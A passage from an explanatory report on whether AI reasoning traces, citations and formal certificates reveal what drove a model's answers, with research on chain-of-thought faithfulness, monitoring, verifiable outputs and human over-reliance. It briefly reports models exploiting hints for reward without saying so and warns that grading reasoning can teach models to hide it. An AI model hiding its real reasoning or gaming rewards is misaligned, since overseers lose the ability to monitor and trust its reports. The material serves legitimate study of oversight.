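Reasoning models produce two texts, the chain of thought (often called thinking tokens) and the answer for the user. Products don't always show both. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the two texts in 10,506 cases from the same experiment, using a list of keywords for each hint.

The keywords appeared in the thinking but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and in the answer alone in only 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with the keywords in its thinking 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B repeated most of its acknowledgments in the answer.

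Keyword matching misses paraphrases, and listed words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" could appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Still, such errors are unlikely to produce a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training rather than deliberate deception. If rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right, nothing encourages the model to mention a hint in that answer.

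The short explanation given with an answer is therefore the weakest evidence of what caused it, and the buyer sees only that explanation when the assistant tells her about clause 14. An owner who can obtain the full chain of thought should keep it, although in about one case in eight neither the chain of thought nor the explanation showed any sign of the hint.

### Cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error

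A second group of tests alters the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, paraphrased them and added mistakes to them. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, that half was probably not needed. They found that the answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

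Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for what separates these tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, for instance by altering a number or confidently asserting a wrong option, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The model could continue correctly without mentioning the error (silent bypass), point out the error and recover (self-correction), or follow the error to a wrong answer (error propagation).

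The main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 21,238 continuations. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the model normally got right 86.5% of the time, only 3.9% of the inserted errors reached the answer. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, where normal accuracy was 74.8%. It was 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks where normal accuracy was 57.9%.

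The kind of error, rather than difficulty, could explain these figures, because only the arithmetic problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tested the other combinations of error and difficulty. Verbal errors in the easy arithmetic problems reached the answer only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

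The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma and followed inserted errors more often. The pattern was much weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, which followed only 16.8% of errors even on BIG-Bench Hard. All three models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and Jia and Mu didn't test large ones.

Human annotators supported the direction of the result more than its exact size. In a random sample, they found that 24% of errors on BIG-Bench Hard had propagated, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

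Jia and Mu call the reasoning on easy tasks decorative, which may go further than their test allows. Suppose someone changes a line of a model's reasoning to say that 5² + 12² is 196, and the model then writes 169 and continues correctly. The model may still have depended on the correct lines it wrote afterwards, even though it didn't depend on the false one. Recovery shows that a model can get past one bad step, which is weaker evidence that the reasoning is decorative than getting the answer with no steps at all.

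They acknowledge that their test measures only whether the written text affects the answer. A model might solve an easy problem internally and also describe its method accurately, and changing the description would then not change the answer.

### Changing a concept inside the model

Some factors that influence an answer leave no trace in the written reasoning, and Barez and colleagues think these can be detected only with access to the model's internals. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a few features from a large set, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

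They have the model answer a question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought, and note which features are active at the point of answering. They then subtract the features common to both runs from the direct run and measure how much the probability of its answer falls:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's answer, *r* is the original list of activations, and *r′* is that list without the shared features. The concepts shared by the reasoning and the direct answer were supporting that answer if the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, a Δ*p* of 0.50, but not if it stays near 0.80.

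In five small models, removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost none. However, the amount of overlap predicted the effect poorly. Questions with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than questions in general to show an above-median effect. Some concepts that mattered to the answer also never appeared in the written reasoning, so a chain of thought can include relevant concepts and still omit something that helped determine the answer.

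Wang and colleagues use only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, to avoid confusing faithfulness with the improvement that reasoning brings. This excludes the cases where the model changed its answer after writing out its reasoning, which are the cases where the reasoning is most likely to have influenced the answer.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

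In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has settled on its answer while still writing as though undecided. They compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from an unfinished chain of thought. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. The second is to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. The third is a monitor, another language model that reads the text so far and either names the answer it indicates or reports that the text doesn't indicate one yet.

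On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS's text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

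One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave over 90% to option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. Another question was about the output of a line of Python. The probe first moved to the answer that is correct in Python 2. When the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, the text and the probe switched to the Python 3 answer at about the same time.

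A probe shows that the answer can be predicted from the activations, but the model may not have finished working it out. Similarly, a person's first guess at an easy question predicts her final answer well, even if she goes on to check it properly. But another result suggests that the later text often contributes little. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Some of the text also appears to be unnecessary on the hard questions in GPQA, where stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens.

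Some of the hesitation was genuine. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and changes of direction were more than twice as frequent per step in chains where the probe was not confident throughout than in chains where it was. They are some evidence that the question was difficult for the model, but they do not reliably show when it changed its answer, because the timing varied with the model and the set of questions.

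### Why the reasoning can still be informative

Written reasoning can fail all these tests as a causal account and still help someone who is watching for problems. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a person or another model can detect the behaviour that matters by reading the reasoning. Monitoring doesn't require a full explanation, only some usable sign in the reasoning when a model is, for example, cheating on a test.

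METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued this in August 2025 after giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise have answered. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Models can follow most hints in the earlier tests, such as "the professor believes the answer is A", without any intermediate work, so they don't need to write about the hint. METR's result fits with what Jia and Mu found on difficult tasks, where the model also has to write out part of its work.

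Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge a model's explanations by whether they help other models predict its behavior. The other models made predictions first without the explanation and then with it. Explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The result also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

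This is good evidence that explanations carry information about how a model decides. It is compatible with the hint test results, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well but omit an unusual influence on one answer. Even with the best explanations, about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

How well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning also depends on how developers train it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. OpenAI researchers warned the same year that rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself risks teaching a model to write whatever earns a good grade and hide its actual reasoning. That is a reason for developers not to show a model's reasoning to the automated graders that supply its rewards.

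### What the owner may infer

Whether a task is easy depends on the model as well as the subject. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reasoning, reports that chain of thought improves accuracy mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic and does little for questions of knowledge. Yet errors in Gemma's reasoning affected it least on school arithmetic, because it could already do the sums. An owner can roughly check how much written reasoning helps on its own tasks by having the model answer cases with known answers, both with and without it. If accuracy is the same, the reasoning is probably not contributing much. Some such check is necessary because the experiments used mostly multiple-choice questions and short problems, and contract review may differ.

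The assistant can probably find the clause on price changes easily, so the manufacturer learns little from its rationale about how it found clause 14. The assistant could have relied on the heading "Charges" without mentioning it. Whether the rationale is tidy or contains a mistake is only weak evidence of whether the answer is right. The lawyer can still check the rationale against the contract.

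Suppose instead that the buyer asks for the highest price the supplier could charge in the third year, given an annual index, a cap in clause 22 and a volume discount. If the assistant can't work this out without writing down the steps, an error in the first year's figure will probably carry through to the third, so the steps are worth checking one by one. If any step is wrong, the lawyer has good reason to reject the figure until somebody recalculates it. If they are all correct, she has checked the written calculation, but not whether something else also influenced the result.

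On both easy and hard tasks, what a rationale mentions is better evidence of what influenced the answer than what it omits. If the chain of thought mentions the buyer's remark that the supplier surely can't raise prices, the manufacturer should suspect that the remark affected the answer. It can't rule out an effect just because the remark goes unmentioned. To check, it would have to ask the question several times with the remark and several times without it, and compare the answers. For the same reason, a lender that copied its reasons for a refusal from a chain of thought would take a legal risk unless it had tested whether changing those factors changed the decision.

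## Outputs that carry evidence a reader can check

Someone who claims that 91 is a composite number can add that it equals 7 × 13. The two factors are a certificate. Anyone who can multiply can use them to confirm the claim, whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a language model.

The method works because checking is easier than finding. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, even if nobody could recover them from the product. Some claims are harder to certify. No factorization can show that 97 is prime, but a reader can divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and get a remainder each time, which is enough because every composite number below 100 has a prime factor below 10. Much larger primes also have certificates, but checking them takes more mathematics. In a contract, a quotation from clause 14 can show that the supplier may raise its prices, but no single quotation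 can show that nothing in the forty pages limits the increase.

### Citations

The most familiar certificate is a citation. The system attaches a source to a sentence, and the reader opens the source to see whether it supports the sentence.

A source can support a claim without having helped produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives fetched documents along with a question. The model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that it is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's night-life. Suppose the model answers from what it learned in training, then looks for something to cite. If it cites the first document, the citation is correct, because the document supports the claim, but unfaithful, because the answer didn't depend on it. If it cites the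 second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect.

A correct citation is enough for the buyer with one question about one contract, but faithfulness matters when the documents change. If the firm renegotiates and clause 14 now forbids increases, an assistant that answers from what such contracts usually contain might still say they are allowed and cite clause 14. The firm could test for this by deleting or rewriting the clause in a copy of the contract and asking again. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on clause 14, unless another clause has the same effect.

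Training a model to get more answers right doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, trained on questions with checkable answers, with the models they started from, measuring how often each attached citations after the fact. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In the twelfth, the trained agent did this more often, by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). This is unsurprising because the training didn't reward models for citing the passages they had used.

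Support is easier to measure than faithfulness. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives figures from two benchmarks. DRBench (2025) used 100 doctoral-level research tasks and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. DRACO (2026) used 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The DRACO scores are marks against a rubric rather than percentages of citations that were supported, so comparing them with the 2025 figures wouldn't show whether systems had improved. Such benchmarks also don't verify that the cited web addresses exist.

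When several agents produce a report together, an unsupported sentence may come from the agent that read the source or from the one that rewrote its notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a way to find out which agent is responsible. The method samples sentences from each agent's output, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest against the material that agent was given. The owner can then fix the agent that makes the mistakes instead of rechecking every report.

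### Decisions that come with their derivation

Many decisions depend on a dozen conditions, and whoever has to defend such a decision needs to know how the conditions combine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. It returns each decision with its derivation, the assumptions behind it and the changes that would reverse it.

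A language model breaks the trial's entry criteria into separate conditions, links each one to its source text, and searches the patient's record for the relevant facts. It marks a condition as observed if the record settles it, as imputed if the record lacks the information but a written policy on missing data supplies a value, and as unresolved otherwise.

A solver then makes the decision. VERDICT uses an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together. If *φ* stands for the trial's requirements and *S* for the patient's observed and imputed values, the rule is

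$$\text{eligible} \iff \phi \wedge S \ \text{can be satisfied}$$

Suppose a trial requires patients to be at least 18, to score at least 60 on a test of kidney function, and to take no blood thinners. A 65-year-old patient scored 48, and neither his record nor the policy covers blood thinners. He is ineligible whether or not he takes them, because 48 is below 60, and the derivation identifies that conflict. A second solver looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is a kidney score of at least 60. VERDICT also lists the assumption that he takes no blood thinners, because if he did, a higher score wouldn't make him eligible.

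If he had scored 72, the decision would have been "eligible", on the same assumption. The solver is allowed to settle unresolved conditions in the patient's favour, so "eligible" means only that nothing known rules the patient out. In one of the paper's examples, VERDICT found a 65-year-old man with symptoms of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement eligible, although the only entry requirement his record confirmed was his age. The word "eligible" would be badly misleading without VERDICT's list of twelve items to confirm at the screening visit, which included a scan to establish that he had a clot at all.

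VERDICT's developers tested it on two sets of patient-trial pairs, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system accepts ineligible patients or misses eligible ones. On the first set, of 552 pairs, VERDICT running on GPT-4.1 scored 0.900, and the best system without a solver scored 0.884. On the second, 363 pairs from a separate benchmark, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776 using GPT-5-mini. Another system with a solver scored only 0.700 on the second set, so a solver alone doesn't explain VERDICT's advantage. The patient records were synthetic. A panel of five GPT-5 judges provided the correct answers for the first set, and a clinician reviewed only a sample.

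The gap was larger on consistency. The developers gave models without a solver an explicit policy for missing data and helped them apply it to each condition, but the models' final decisions matched the policy in only 71% to 81% of cases.

They also tested whether rejections depended on their stated reasons. They rewrote the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. If the reasons had driven the decision, it should have changed from ineligible to eligible. For systems without a solver, it changed in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who audited a sample of the rewritten records considered only about 80% of them valid, so bad rewriting may explain some of the unchanged decisions. For VERDICT the rate is 100% by construction, but this guarantee covers only the formal conditions, and the language model could still misread the revised text of a real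 record.

A clinician compared rationales without knowing which system wrote them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one other system, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against a second, with two ties. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person and 32 cases.

VERDICT's answers differed from the benchmark's on 59 of 363 pairs. In 31 of those cases it had handled missing information differently, and in 10 it had misread the text. An auditor can verify the derivation by rerunning the solver, but only someone who knows medicine can judge whether the formal conditions match the trial and the patient. The links to the source text are more useful for catching a condition the model translated badly than one it left out.

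Leonelli (2026) meets the same difficulty in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, which proposes a way to decide claims for state benefits. Experts would build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables such as income and residency with the probabilities that connect them. A language model would propose values from the claimant's documents, and the network would return incoherent values for review. A claimant could then dispute a particular variable or connection. Leonelli says that translating language into the network is still an unsolved problem. If the model's first reading determined which variables to consider, a misreading could remove the variable that would have exposed it, so the proposal always includes a fixed set of basic variables.

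### No certificate, no verdict

VERDICT returns "eligible" or "ineligible" even when most of the facts are missing. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, argues that in high-stakes uses a system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that outsiders can inspect and contest, and must otherwise return "Undetermined". The rule is inspired by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's view that a mathematical statement has no truth value until someone has proved or refuted it.

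The three statuses, Asserted, Denied and Undetermined, describe what the system is entitled to say. Jülich doesn't apply Brouwer's view of truth to politics or medicine. A minister either took bribes or didn't, even when a chatbot isn't entitled to say which.

That is Jülich's own example. Citizens ask a chatbot whether an energy minister behaved corruptly when he leased out national oil reserves. The chatbot gives the evidence a score between 0 and 1, and a public authority has set 0.7 as the threshold for asserting corruption. An ordinary system might calculate 0.73 and reply that corruption is likely. Under the rule, the chatbot must instead establish a lower bound *ℓ* and an upper bound *u* for the score and compare both with the threshold *τ*:

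$$\text{status} = \begin{cases} \text{Asserted} & \text{if } \ell \geq \tau \\ \text{Denied} & \text{if } u < \tau \\ \text{Undetermined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Public record | Bounds on the score | Status at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and anonymous allegations | 0.42 to 0.81 | Undetermined, because the threshold lies between the bounds |
| A congressional report with contracts and sworn testimony | 0.76 to 0.84 | Asserted, because even the lower bound exceeds 0.7 |
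| Alternatively, a report and court proceedings that clear the minister | 0.12 to 0.29 | Denied, because even the upper bound is below 0.7 |

More computation can narrow the bounds without new evidence. Once the bounds settle the question, narrowing them further can't change the answer, but new evidence can. The certificate must also identify the evidence, establish where it came from and explain how to challenge it. When the system returns "Undetermined", it must give the kind of reason: the evidence is insufficient, the question or source is outside the agreed scope, the bounds don't settle the question, or the computing budget ran out. For example, the contract assistant could report insufficient evidence if clause 14 referred to a price schedule that nobody had uploaded, so the buyer would know which document to find.

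Jülich supports the third status, "Undetermined", with a design lemma. If a system answers every question in its declared scope with "Asserted" or "Denied", and every answer comes with a certificate that establishes it, then the system is a decision procedure for those questions, because running it and checking the certificate decides any of them. So if no such procedure exists for some of the questions, the system must either sometimes return "Undetermined" or give answers it can't certify.

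The lemma holds in a simple case, deciding whether a number from 2 to 100 is composite. The system can certify each yes with two factors and each no with a list of failed divisions, so it never needs a third status. Denials need certificates too, because otherwise a system that decided nothing could deny everything and still never make an uncertified assertion.

Applied to the chatbot, the lemma, which the paper calls elementary, shows only that a system can't meet demanding requirements and also always give a verdict. It doesn't settle how demanding those requirements should be. A computer's score is a definite number, and anyone can see that 0.73 exceeds 0.7. If the only question were whether the score exceeded the threshold, the score itself would be the certificate and "Undetermined" would never arise. It arises, as Jülich acknowledges, because the deployment's rules require more. For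 example, they may require that the result survive small changes to the input or different ways of weighing the evidence.

Bounds are also hard to obtain for large models. The standard method passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, and the range tends to widen along the way. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but treating the two terms as separate ranges gives a result anywhere between −1 and 1. This extra width accumulates over many layers, and Jülich concedes that the bounds for large language models become too wide to be useful. Jülich suggests weaker substitutes. One is conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee covers a series of cases as a whole. Another is a small verifiable component that makes the final decision on top of an ordinary model.

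A vendor can also manipulate abstention. It could narrow the declared scope to exclude awkward questions, cut the computing budget so that the system stops early, or lower the standard for a certificate so that the system abstains less. Jülich therefore wants outside auditors to control these settings. Jülich also warns that people whose circumstances are poorly represented in the data may receive "Undetermined" more often, which could mean longer delays in a benefits office.

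Deciding who vouches for the score is harder. In the example, the lower bound of 0.42 reflects how weakly the documents support the allegation, and the program reaches the upper bound of 0.81 by giving unverified reports the greatest weight. Someone could certify both calculations without showing that the program weighs evidence sensibly. Jülich accepts that the certificate doesn't guarantee the claim is true, and leaves the threshold to public institutions. But their choice of 0.7 means little unless someone has established what 0.7 measures. To do that, someone would have to compare the program's scores with cases that courts or inquiries had already settled, and be ready to defend the comparison.

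The difference between the first answer and the second was the congressional report, which any citizen can read. Someone disputing the chatbot's conclusion would do better to start with that report than with the figures 0.76 and 0.84. The rule is therefore most useful where the certificate consists mainly of such documents, as it would for a contract.

### Programs that prove their answers

Computer scientists have long designed certifying algorithms, which return a result together with a witness that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a manager wants to divide staff into two teams so that no two people who have quarrelled end up together. If the division is possible, the algorithm returns the two teams, and a checker confirms that no quarrel falls inside either. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns a ring of an odd number of people in which each has quarrelled with the next,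 such as three people who have all quarrelled with one another. Any division would put two neighbours in the ring on the same team. Because both answers come with a witness, a sound checker will reject any wrong answer caused by a bug in the algorithm.

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) extend the idea to learned systems in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier, a fixed program that may ask it a series of questions. Let *F*(*x*) be the correct answer to input *x*. The verifier must have two properties:

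- **Completeness:** for every *x*, there is an honest way of answering the verifier's questions that makes it accept *F*(*x*) with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every *x* and every wrong answer, no strategy, however clever or deceptive, makes the verifier accept with probability greater than a small number *s*.

A model is self-proving to degree *β* if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least *β*. This probability is an average over the distribution, so it depends on which inputs the owner expects. Soundness holds for each input separately, regardless of how the model was trained.

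Suppose that *s* is 0.001 and the verifier accepts 96% of a model's answers. The probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted is at most 0.001, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is at most

$$\frac{s}{\beta} = \frac{0.001}{0.96} \approx 0.00104$$

or about one in a thousand. The owner would know this without estimating how often the model is right. The 4% that the verifier rejects may include correct answers, because a model can know an answer and still fail to prove it.

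Amit and colleagues tried this with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 91 and 35 it is 7. The model also supplies two whole numbers, in this case 2 and −5, such that

$$2 \times 91 - 5 \times 35 = 182 - 175 = 7$$

The verifier confirms that 7 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 7, so no larger common divisor exists and the soundness error is zero. In experiments, a small model gave the right divisor more often than it gave an acceptable proof. Including more of the intermediate steps in the training examples reduced the gap.

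The method requires a verifier that someone has shown to be sound, which in turn requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Arithmetic has such a definition, but a question like whether clause 14 of a contract lets the supplier raise its prices has none until someone translates the contract into formal rules.

### Formal proofs and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can have a computer check almost any kind of theorem if they write the statement and the proof in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so the method used to find the proof doesn't need to be reliable. Lean can also list the assumptions a theorem depends on, which exposes any gap the writer filled with a placeholder.

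In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of mathematical results. It supplied Lean versions of many proofs, but for only about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch.

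When a result has a complete Lean proof, a specialist can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Without a Lean proof, someone has to follow the argument line by line. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described such research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, it also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

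If a sign error breaks an argument, Lean won't accept a formal version of that argument. Lean is much less help with missing hypotheses and citations. If a manuscript omits a hypothesis that the formal version includes, the formal proof can be valid while the manuscript's theorem is false. Lean also doesn't check citations. The model produced Lean versions of every argument in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which could give readers a false impression of what was new even if the proofs are valid.

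The same model that found the August results also formalised them. The kernel independently checks the reasoning, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant, so somebody has to read the statement.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A formal proof establishes only the statement that the kernel checked. If that statement differs from the intended claim, the proof gives no reason to believe the claim, however many correct steps it contains.

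The difference between a formal statement and the intended problem can be small. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for fluid motion in three dimensions always have well-behaved solutions. A formal statement about two dimensions would look almost the same, but mathematicians settled that case decades ago. The kernel would accept a proof of the two-dimensional statement, even though it would contribute nothing to the open problem.

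Definitions can cause the same trouble. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so that every division has a result. It also defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative. Both conventions are convenient and well documented, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that looks like the intended claim but means something else.

A statement can also be true because its conditions never hold. A theorem about every contract whose price cap is both below 3% and above 5% is easy to prove, whatever it concludes, because no such contract exists. A reader can guard against this by asking for a proof that at least one example meets the conditions. The reader can also derive some familiar consequences from the definitions and check that they come out as expected. These tests catch some bad statements, but they can't show that a statement says what the reader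 had in mind.

The manufacturer would face this problem if it had the supply agreement translated into Lean. If the translation left out clause 22's cap on price increases, Lean could accept a proof that the supplier may raise its prices by 9%. The lawyer could find the mistake only by comparing the translation with the contract.

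## What people do with the reasons they are shown

A lawyer can catch an AI assistant's mistakes about a contract by comparing its answer with the contract, but only if she opens it. Researchers have run dozens of experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. In many of the earlier experiments, explanations led people to accept more of the system's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Accepting the wrong ones is called over-reliance.

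### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less work than solving the problem from scratch. They count decisions as improved only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. A system says that a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the route. Finding one could mean trying every passage, but anyone can trace a highlighted line and see whether it crosses a wall. A person who can check this well gains even from a poor system. Suppose a system is right 10% of the time, a person working alone is right 80% of the time, and she can always tell when the system is right. She accepts its correct answers and solves the other problems herself. If *a* is the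 system's accuracy and *h* is hers, their joint accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

The formula assumes that she does as well on the problems the system gets wrong as on the rest. If the system is right 90% of the time, the result would be 0.98.

The highlighted route can only confirm that the maze has a way out. If the route runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them helps little, though Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would help. A quotation from clause 14 has the same limitation.

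Explanations help much less with a medical prognosis, such as whether a patient's breast cancer will return. A doctor who confirms the factors the system lists still has to make his own prognosis to judge the prediction. Fok and Weld add that chance limits how well anyone can verify a prediction about whether an offender will commit another crime. An explanation can sometimes expose a blunder, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare, because the reasons behind a system's mistakes are often plausible.

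Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three people also achieved it when shown only the system's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the results.

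### Recent experiments with rationales and citations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

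*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder problems. In this study, 125 high-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Again, half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation, or none.

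| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| | Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
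| | Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Each overall figure for the first study is the average of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers. The figures are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the differences between rows are more informative than the figures themselves.

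In that study, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. When sources were available, people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. The linked pages were mostly accurate even when the model's answer was wrong, so opening them could help people catch errors, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

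Some people also read the explanations critically. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's people, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants did better with these explanations than with consistent ones.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so on average it helped them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly, though the result for the one-sided argument fits it somewhat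 better.

People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about seven percentage points below the group with no explanation. This is promising, but chance alone could easily produce a gap that size, because each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers. Debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge, takes the idea further.

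Participants' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. An owner who chose explanations by user satisfaction could end up with the most persuasive ones.

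Long chains of thought are also tiring to check. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the chains were too long and had no summary. Some checked individual steps by searching the web, which fits Fok and Weld's account because the search results gave them something to compare the steps with.

Confidence scores are easier to read, but they may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. When several answers had similar scores, people couldn't tell which were wrong.

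### Whether an accurate system needs explanations

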